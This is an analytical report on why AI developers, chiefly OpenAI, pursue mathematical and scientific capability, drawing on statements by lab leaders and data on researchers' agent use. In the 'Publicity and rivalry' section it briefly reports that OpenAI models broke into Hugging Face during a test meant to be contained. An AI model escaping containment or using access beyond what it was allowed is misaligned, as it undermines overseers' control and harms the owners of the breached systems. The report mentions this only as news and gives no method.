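# Why AI developers might prioritise mathematical and scientific capability for internal research use

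## What is internal research use, and why does it bear on mathematics and science?

Internal research use means an AI developer's use of its own models in its own research. This report mainly concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, and their research on AI, in which today's models help staff build the next ones. Since the middle of 2025 these companies have also put visible effort into models that do mathematics and science. One explanation is that they want strong mathematical models for their own use because they expect such models to be good at improving AI.

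The effort needs explaining because proofs of open problems have few direct buyers. For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Engineers use those equations for aircraft wings, weather forecasts and blood flow. But when Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, asked Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, how the proof affected his field, he answered "not much". The equations were always an approximation, and the breakdown occurs in a setting so contrived that it probably matches no physical system. Beroz does see a possible later use in software that simulates air flow well enough to replace some work with physical prototypes. He reckons that prototype work takes about half the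 time and cost of developing an aeroplane. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, took a similar view of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. He knew of no direct practical implications, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

A return of that kind is slow, and anyone can benefit from it because nobody can charge for a published theorem, but the developer pays for the work. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is more than the $1 million prize for solving the problem.

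Most of the public results appeared within a sixteen-month period. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and two outside accounts, Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) and djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

- July 2025: models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
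- November 2025: OpenAI publishes case studies of GPT-5 in scientific research.
- February 2026: an internal OpenAI model attempts First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems.
- May 2026: OpenAI announces a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture.
- By 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes ten results on open problems.
- September 2026: OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes proof.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once.
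- November 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis.

### Internal models and the research they might serve

An internal model is one that a developer runs for its own staff or experiments and has not released to the public. Often a model is internal only until its release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". The software developer Willison (2026) was already discussing those results on 1 August, and the public got GPT-6 Astra only in early September. By then OpenAI had another internal model, which it described to reporters as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Other internal systems are specialised tools. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes two at Google DeepMind that were not open to the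 public in April 2026. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes programs and a search procedure keeps varying the better ones. FullProof is a proof-writing system built on Gemini. Outside mathematicians used both by working with people at the company.

AI research is the work of making better AI systems. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers gradually so that the model makes fewer errors. The basic method, gradient descent, is like walking down a hill in fog by repeatedly checking which way the ground slopes and taking a step down. Researchers try to improve everything around that procedure. They might propose different training data or a different rule for the size of each step, then write the code, try the idea on a small model, and check whether the gain is real or an accident of that one run. If the gain holds up, the team uses the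 idea in a large training run that can occupy a data centre for weeks, then tests the finished model and tries to work out what went wrong. Some of this work is mathematical, but much of it is programming, waiting for machines, and deciding what to try next. Deciding what to try next takes research judgement, the ability to choose good questions, experiments and proposals, and a model could be excellent at proofs without having much of it.

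Developers also do science that has little or nothing to do with AI. Google designs its own chips, Google DeepMind has worked on new materials, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs looks for drugs. OpenAI took part in a physics collaboration in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula about gluons, the particles that bind quarks, and an internal model then proved it. AI research differs from such work because it feeds back into itself. A better training method yields a better model, which can help to find the next training method. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement when AI systems do a growing part of the work. A drug candidate may be worth a lot of money, but it doesn't improve the models. Chip design falls in between, because faster chips shorten later training runs.

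Alpöge used internal Claude models to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a question about where a certain function equals zero and hence about how often prime numbers occur. This is internal research use in pure mathematics, and it is not direct evidence that anyone at Anthropic uses the same mathematical skill to build models.

### Agents, rewards and Lean

Much of the recent mathematics came from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code runner, whereas a plain chatbot writes one reply and stops. Agents can also direct other agents. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that in an earlier attempt on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased version of Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

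Models get good at long tasks partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The scoring is the awkward part. People who grade essays or business plans are slow and disagree with one another. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the right one and return a 1 or a 0, and for a programming task the code can run a set of tests. Such a score is a verifiable reward, and mathematics can supply it in bulk. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the same property, that "answers can be verified automatically", as a reason why few domains test reasoning so clearly. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the abilities of models.)

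This method gives a score of 1 to a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, and it can't grade a proof, which has no final number to compare. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows how much this matters for research problems. OpenAI first thought its model's attempt at the second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It judged that at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being right, but an uncertain judgement like this is hard to use as a training score.

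Lean, a programming language for proofs, closes much of the gap. The author writes the theorem and the argument in Lean, and a checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Williams reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers, so it could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Nobody could yet say what new ideas the proof contained. That is a serious shortcoming for a mathematician, but it hardly matters to a developer who needs a score, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof whether or not anyone understands it.

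### What it means to prioritise a capability

A developer can prioritise mathematics when choosing training tasks, allocating computing power, and deciding what to measure and publish. Evidence that it does so in one of these decisions is weak evidence that it does so in the others.

Outsiders hear least about training tasks. The closest to a direct statement is from James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in February 2026 that "a primary focus" for a model then in training was more rigorous thinking, so that it could work for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions. Mathematics requires that kind of rigour, but so does other work, and Lee did not describe the training tasks.

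When the First Proof problems appeared, Lee tested the half-trained model on them over a weekend. It solved two, and by OpenAI's estimate at least three more as training went on. Developers have used mathematics to test models for years. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls that in 2024 a set of grade-school problems was still the standard test for a new model. As each set became too easy, developers moved to a harder one, up to the problems of the American olympiad. A company could run all of these tests without training its models on mathematics. It could even make discoveries that way, since the unit-distance disproof of May 2026 came out of an evaluation.

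Spending varies widely from one result to another. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten results would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for Sol, another of its models. That estimate excludes the write-up and the translation into Lean, but the "millions of dollars" for the Navier–Stokes proof alone is still at least a thousand times as much. Although $2,000 is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, spending millions on one proof reflects a decision to pursue that particular problem.

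Publication is another separate choice. A company could train hard on mathematics and say little about it, or heavily promote results on which it spent almost nothing. Failures are seldom publicised. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Quanta Magazine, speaks of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A paper that Tao wrote with a colleague and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind was unusually complete in reporting failures. Of the 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve, it improved slightly on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

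Anthropic is a good example of why to distinguish the four. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude models did worse at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, though the gap seemed to be narrowing. Six months later an Anthropic employee used Claude to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The proof alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had changed its training tasks in between, used far more computing power, or simply had a first-rate mathematician on staff who wanted to try.

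### The candidate explanations

Four explanations for the effort are worth testing, and a developer could act on all of them at once.

The developers may want the capability for their own research. OpenAI is building what it calls an automated researcher, a system meant to work on problems by itself for long periods, and some AI research visibly involves mathematics. In 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to prove that a faster relative of gradient descent, devised by Yurii Nesterov in 1983, settles on the lowest point instead of oscillating around it forever. Ryu went to work for OpenAI a few months after sharing the paper. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation needed to make models more capable, but adds that nobody knows for sure. These cases are suggestive but not enough to establish the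 explanation, which holds only if staff routinely use models in this way and if mathematical skill, beyond programming skill, accounts for much of the models' usefulness to them.

Mathematics may also be useful for training and testing general reasoning. Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI makes this case in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. A proof can require consistent reasoning over days or years, and one mistake invalidates it, so a model that can produce proofs must be able to find and repair its own errors. Bubeck compares this with schooling, where most pupils who learn mathematics never prove anything afterwards. The idea predates the recent results. *Math for AI* (2024) describes research that adds mathematical material to training in the hope of improving reasoning elsewhere. The argument depends on transfer, which means that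 training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Williams doubts that transfer reaches very far, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even if transfer is strong, it remains unclear whether a company wants general reasoning to sell or to use in its own research.

A third possibility is that the benefit lies outside the company's research, in publicity, customers or science at large. The Riemann proof made general news, under headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). OpenAI has offered free access to its best ChatGPT models to 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, some of whom may later pay or persuade their universities to. Developers also describe scientific progress as a goal in itself. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company tests its internal models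 on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called many aspects of science "a combination of engineering plus mathematics". Theorems have few buyers, but a drug company with no use for the Riemann hypothesis might still pay for the model that proved it.

Finally, mathematical strength may be a by-product of general training. OpenAI describes the model that reached gold-medal level in July 2025 as a general-purpose reasoning model, and Bubeck says that the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics. If so, there is no special training effort to explain, only decisions to try a capable model on famous problems and publicise the results. However, the leading models are not all strong in the same subjects. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate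 versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. These gaps are small, but it is not obvious why they would appear if mathematical strength were purely a by-product.

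## What reasons do developers give, and what other motives are suggested?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said at least twice that better mathematics research is not a priority for the company. OpenAI has published most of the results that need explaining, so any account of the developers' motives has to address his statements.

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that success in contests proves "the technology works", but that an automated mathematician is "not something we're going to prioritize now". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, he wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but that it feels more urgency about recursive self-improvement and about automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

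Pachocki treats mathematics research and self-improving AI as competing for his researchers' attention. This counts against the simplest version of the internal-use explanation, because he would not have to choose between them if he thought a better theorem-prover was the quickest way to a better AI researcher.

Pachocki gave mathematics more credit on a podcast for people who build products with AI, also in March 2026. The host said it was obvious how better coding helps AI research, and asked how mathematics does. Pachocki's main answer, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, was that it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software. Mathematics problems can also be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer. He said mathematics had been a "North Star"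 for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the models could solve simple problems but not olympiad ones, it was clear what to work on next.

Pachocki also made the stronger claim that measuring progress in mathematics remains useful because "there is a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research". He supported this by mentioning that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. This is weak evidence, because people who do well at mathematics tend to be good at many things and OpenAI hires the best of them, so the pattern would appear even if they never used what they learnt from proofs. The evidence also concerns people, and a model may not learn in the same way.

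His reaction to First Proof may explain more of his enthusiasm than the hiring record does. One of the ten problems came from the field of his doctorate. He said he had seen the model reach ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to find in a week or two, and that this increased his sense of urgency.

Even so, he told the podcast that OpenAI was changing its North Stars. The models had passed the olympiad milestones and moved on to research problems, and the company was now "very focused" on making the next ones useful in the real world. The March interviews and the September essay are therefore reasonably consistent. Mathematics guided the development of reasoning models until they became good at it, and then lost some of that role. On this account, most of OpenAI's famous results, from the unit-distance disproof in May onwards, came after mathematics was no longer a main target.

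### The automated researcher

OpenAI says it does prioritise developing an automated researcher. In August 2025, Pachocki gave a talk called *Automating Discovery* to a Berkeley audience. A month later, Pachocki, Mark Chen (OpenAI's chief research officer) and colleagues discussed the idea in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an episode of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. The firm advertised the episode with the prospect of an automated researcher whose new ideas would have "real economic impact".

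In a public livestream that autumn, Pachocki said OpenAI expected to have systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems that could do more advanced AI research by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, found the prediction strikingly specific and described AI that can do research to improve itself as a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

On the March podcast, Pachocki distinguished an AI intern from an AI researcher by how long the system can work alone and how precisely someone has to specify the task. He expected that by the end of the year staff could give the system a specific idea for improving the models, but not that they could say "Go solve alignment" and leave it to work alone.

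OpenAI declared the intern goal met on 6 September 2026, the day of Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements, and a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. The 2028 goal is much more demanding. Fortune (2026), reporting on both posts, described a system that could set its own research questions, which takes research judgement as well as skill in carrying out instructions.

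The company gave public-spirited reasons for wanting such a system. It said automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, help to solve alignment, and produce defences against dangerous AI agents. Pachocki was blunter in his essay, writing that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". This competitive reason would apply equally to a company with no interest in alignment. He added that he was describing where the current path leads, not recommending a great acceleration of AI research as the right collective choice.

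None of these reasons involves mathematics. OpenAI says agents already speed up its research by writing code, running experiments and fixing infrastructure. Its posts about the automated researcher give no indication that the company was also producing hundreds of theorems.

### Mathematics as a test of long reasoning

Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, two mathematicians at OpenAI, made the fullest argument for mathematics to a general audience on the company's podcast. They start from the fact that a single mistake ruins a proof. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step proof without a mistake. Bubeck and Ryu want models to learn to catch and repair such mistakes in mathematics, then apply that ability in biology, materials science and other fields.

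Bubeck also measures progress by what he calls "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can reproduce. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do.) According to The Decoder, he said it had grown from minutes two years earlier to days or even a week by the time of the podcast, with weeks and months as the next target. The argument is linked to the automated researcher because both depend on a model working alone for a long time without going astray.

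Ryu's experience supports only part of the argument. He had spent more than 40 hours on his question about Nesterov's method without AI and got nowhere, then settled it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. But Ryu caught the errors and steered the conversation towards the promising directions. The model was very useful to an expert, but it lacked the ability that is supposed to make mathematics a good test. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in August 2026 the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that the best ones explain the easy parts of a proof at too much length and hurry through the hard parts. If a model cannot tell a reader which parts are difficult, it is hard to be sure that it can identify where its argument might fail.

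Another difficulty is that errors in mathematics are unusually clear, because a step either follows or it doesn't. In AI research, a training run can disappoint for many reasons, and choosing a dull experiment involves no false step. On the March podcast, Pachocki answered that if a problem takes a year to solve, anyone can check the solution at the end, but what to do on the first day is an open-ended question, and the model has to judge whether its partial work is getting anywhere. He thinks tasks where success is vague throughout pose the same difficulty. This is a better argument than Bubeck's comparison with schooling because it identifies the skill that mathematics and research would share.

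The argument applies to any long task with a checkable result, so it does not by itself explain why a developer would choose mathematics over code. Pachocki's reason is that programming is harder to score than it looks. A program can pass its tests and still have badly chosen abstractions or fail on untested cases.

At least one outsider accepts the general idea. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among about 40 people who met at OpenAI's offices in August 2026. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *This may be the first academic profession*, that some AI companies chose mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence".

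The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a less flattering explanation in an email that the AI critic Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Newport wrote that few markets are smaller than academic mathematics, and compared the developers to someone who searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Pachocki partly concedes the point in his essay, where he wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. If so, models would become strong at mathematics sooner than at research judgement, whatever their developers wanted most.

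### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Anthropic's leaders talk more about code than about mathematics. In a January 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was already speeding up work on the company's next models by writing much of its code, and that one generation of AI might be only a year or two from building the next by itself. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code for the company's AI systems, though developers still had to check it line by line. Amodei's October 2024 essay listed proving unsolved theorems among the abilities of a powerful AI, but the scientific benefits it focused on were in biology and neuroscience.

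Anthropic's researchers give a more specific, safety-related reason for automating their work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents did better than human researchers. The researchers are making a direct case to their peers for internal research use, and it does not depend on skill at proving theorems.

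Anthropic has explained less about its mathematics. One employee told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and repeated prompts such as "keep going" eventually led to a new result on a related problem. That looks more like an employee experimenting than a company carrying out a research plan. Levent Alpöge announced another result, on perpendicular vectors in 668 dimensions, in a social media post made up entirely of plus and minus signs. Neither he nor Anthropic answered The Philadelphia Inquirer's request for comment.

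Google DeepMind says its purpose is science. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has for years described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He has a better record to support this than his competitors do, since he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If science is the company's goal, that is reason enough to build models that do mathematics. Thang Luong, a researcher there, has also said that Google wants longer proofs. He told Nature that models in internal testing could already exceed the limit at the time of three or four pages, and might soon reach ten. A hundred pages was still beyond them, he said, "but we are working towards there". Luong did not say what Google would do with a model that could write such proofs.

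The Chinese developer DeepSeek had earlier given a reason similar to Pachocki's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that mathematics and code are a natural testing ground for general intelligence. Like the board game Go, he said, they are closed systems where a program can verify the outcome and a model might become very capable by teaching itself. This reason concerns how to train a model rather than what to use it for.

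### Publicity and rivalry

OpenAI introduced Astra in the third paragraph of its 1 August post on ten open problems. Gizmodo noted this odd placement in its headline, *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*.

The timing makes a publicity motive plausible. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during what should have been a contained test. The unreleased model was not Astra, but Gizmodo received no answer before publication when it asked how the two were related. A list of mathematical breakthroughs was a much better setting for presenting a new model. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and Willison described the ten results as "OpenAI's turn to flex".

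OpenAI reasonably answers that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development, so it would have had the results anyway. If so, publicity explains why and when it wrote the post, but not why the model could solve the problems.

The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to describe as routine evaluation. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set its newest internal model to work on the remaining problems, using roughly 10,000 agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rumours concerned Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. According to Axios, OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money and presents the proof as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving.

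If OpenAI hoped for admiration, it also drew a lot of criticism. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learnt about from them. Altman replied that the two approaches appeared to be different. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reported that twenty-four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed a letter of objection. The criticism continued in November, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that the firm's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances.

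OpenAI may still have been seeking good publicity, even though the reception was poor. It had misjudged reactions before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found existing answers online, and Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called it an embarrassing blunder. A similar post by Bubeck led to a public quarrel with Hassabis. Futurism's *Do the Math* accused AI companies of using science and mathematics to "hijack some credibility".

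That accusation was fair when the solutions were not new, but it is weaker now that the models prove important theorems. Critics now focus on what OpenAI does not disclose. After hundreds of results were released in October 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that nobody outside OpenAI knew what procedure was used, how the system was trained or how often it failed. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or merely "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". A system of the narrower kind would be of little use for AI research.

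Rivalry best explains the Navier–Stokes run, and Altman more or less said so. But it explains only a week of computing, because OpenAI already had the model when it heard the rumours.

### Recruits, investors and customers

Pachocki's remark about trained mathematicians suggests that impressive mathematical results may also help OpenAI to recruit, if its best researchers come from mathematics. The most prominent example is Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July 2026 that he would join OpenAI, at the ceremony where he received one of the highest honours in mathematics. The next month he helped to organise the meeting at its offices about what would remain for human mathematicians to do. Bubeck, another organiser, suggested there that the field might pivot to AI safety.

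Tsimerman's move is a poor example of a company hiring mathematicians to do mathematics, since he is joining to work on AI safety. He also described the meeting as a chance for dialogue. The letter from the Fields medallists suggests that OpenAI's methods may drive away some of the people its results attract. Recruitment is probably a benefit of the work, but nobody has produced evidence that developers do the work partly to recruit.

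Developers' wish to attract investors is hard to separate from their interest in internal research use. When Pachocki and Chen spoke to Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, they were promoting an automated researcher, and a theorem is a convenient sign that one is possible. An investor who backs that prospect is funding internal research use. The companies may exaggerate, and the Philadelphia Inquirer noted that their predictions about scientific discovery have served as corporate marketing for years. However, OpenAI attached dates to its predictions, so anyone can check whether it misses them.

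The results are also cheap by the standards of advertising. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. A company could spend that on publicity alone without changing its research plans.

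Selling to scientists is the motive OpenAI discusses most readily. In its post on the ten results, OpenAI begins by saying that it wants to give scientists and mathematicians tools that speed up discovery, and it gives this as the reason for the free ChatGPT access. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released products for researchers in 2026. Newport's point about the size of the market applies to mathematicians, but drug and materials companies have far more money to spend. Bubeck says that progress in other sciences should follow because OpenAI's training methods are general.

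The Navier–Stokes episode fits this explanation poorly, because a company mainly concerned with selling to scientists would have had good reason to avoid that problem. Scientists will not bring unpublished work to a company they suspect of competing with them. OpenAI said it had not accessed Buckmaster's or Alpöge's specific data while pursuing the proof, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

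### How far to believe the statements

Speakers gave up nothing by offering most of the stated reasons. Bubeck and Ryu argued for the importance of their own subject on their employer's podcast. Hassabis's account of his company's purpose and the hope of automating safety research both appeal to almost any audience. These statements may all be sincere, but the speakers would have had reason to make them even if they were not.

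Altman's admission about the rumours is more credible because it was embarrassing. He confirmed that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on a problem after hearing about a rival's success, at a time when mathematicians were accusing it of that sort of behaviour. Pachocki's statement that recursive self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier also deserves some weight, because it invites regulation and alarms people who already fear an uncontrolled race, although it also shows investors that OpenAI intends to win. In the same essay he wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, which is an uncomfortable thing for OpenAI's chief scientist to publish.

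His statement that mathematics research is not a priority looks like an admission against interest, but it is also flattering, because results seem more impressive if the company was not trying very hard. He published the essay on a Sunday, five days after the Navier–Stokes effort began, and OpenAI announced the proof on the Tuesday. The statement is more believable because he had said much the same in March, before any of the famous results.

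It is still strange to spend millions on something that is not a priority. Most likely, Pachocki was talking about what OpenAI trains its models to do, and the millions were spent on running an existing model. Even $4 million for the October results would be a small sum for OpenAI, and neither project required redesigning the training.

Pachocki's own account contains a harder conflict. If mathematical reasoning transfers to AI research, urgency about self-improvement should be a reason to do more mathematics, but he treats it as a reason to do less. He may think that the transfer comes from reasoning in general and that specialised skill at research mathematics adds little, or that the models are now good enough at mathematics and something else limits them as researchers. Either way, he must expect more from working on AI research directly than from further gains in mathematics. The internal-use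 explanation therefore fits OpenAI's earlier work, when mathematics guided the reasoning models, better than it fits the theorems of 2026. Google may be different, since Luong described longer proofs as something the company was still working towards.

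## What do researchers inside the labs use their models for?

Researchers at the leading labs use their models mostly to write code, run experiments and fix things that break. Some of that work may be mathematical, but it is hard to tell how much from the companies' records. OpenAI and Anthropic have each studied their own staff. The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing that it had met its research-intern goal.

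### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI measured how much its research staff used coding agents, mainly its own product, Codex, and valued that usage at the prices outside developers pay to run its models. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's usage was worth more than $600 a day, and usage at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000 a day. These figures are a better measure of usage than of OpenAI's spending, because running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than its customers pay.

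Given those two numbers, the top tenth of the staff must have used more than twice as much as the whole bottom half combined, so any total for the research organisation mostly reflects heavy users. OpenAI uses "researcher" for everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI also compared the agents' total running time with total human working time. The agents' total was lower until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays, so this ratio does not necessarily mean that each person had three assistants. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

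The number of experiments per active experimenter was also higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. Staff with more computing power would probably run more experiments even if they wrote all the code themselves, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

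Research staff at OpenAI took up agents faster than their colleagues did. The company reported that researchers' median use in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), which compared the agent Codex with the chatbot ChatGPT, 99.8% of the tokens that models produced for OpenAI's employees came from Codex.

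OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November, showing another steep rise in use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October, about four times the August figure, and 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that people valued the agents and were not using them only because they were free.

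### What the agents were doing

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens using a list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI had published in June. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. That database is too coarse for sorting AI research tasks. The first task it lists for the occupation closest to AI researcher is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any part of the job.

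Epoch AI compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, splitting a task in two if AI might take over the parts at very different times. It rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI already did. A rating of 2 means AI assists a person who does most of the work. A 4 means AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and a 5 means AI needs little or no human involvement.

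The tasks fall into six phases of the research cycle. The mathematical examples in the table below are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI's list.

| Phase | What it covers | Where mathematics might come in |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Predicting from small runs whether an idea will pay off in a large one |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Deriving a new rule for adjusting the model during training |
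| Build | Code and datasets | Rearranging a calculation so that it needs fewer steps |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Tracing an unstable run to a rounding error |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Explaining why a model learnt quickly and then stopped improving |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing out a derivation for colleagues |

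In January the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August every category of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

Technical help covers questions that a researcher might otherwise take to a colleague, such as why an experiment fails to start. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also became less frequent on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This is some of the best evidence in the September post that the agents do useful work, because it shows that staff changed their behaviour, whereas token counts would rise even if most of the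 agents' output were useless.

Monitoring large training runs suits AI agents because they can work around the clock. A run can go wrong at any hour, and someone has to notice and fix it before it wastes much computing time. Agents seem to be fairly good at this. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's November data, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a model after training). Monitoring may have grown partly because researchers are learning which jobs they can safely hand over.

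OpenAI used another agent to judge whether each task succeeded, and estimated difficulty by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. The Rundown AI reports that the share of tasks the agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate.

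These success rates are also a limited measure of research ability, because in the September analysis OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. A program that crashes has clearly failed, but a conjecture about why a model learns slowly may stay unresolved for months. The rates therefore describe the checkable part of the job, and are probably a weaker measure of the thinking that researchers find hardest.

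### Why the figures hide mathematics

Epoch AI's list divides research by stage, but researchers might need mathematics at any stage. For example, a researcher might ask an agent why a training run became unstable, and the agent might derive a condition that the size of each training step must satisfy. Someone classifying the tokens could count the question as technical help, the derivation as analysis and the resulting fix as code, without recording the mathematics separately, even if it was the only difficult part.

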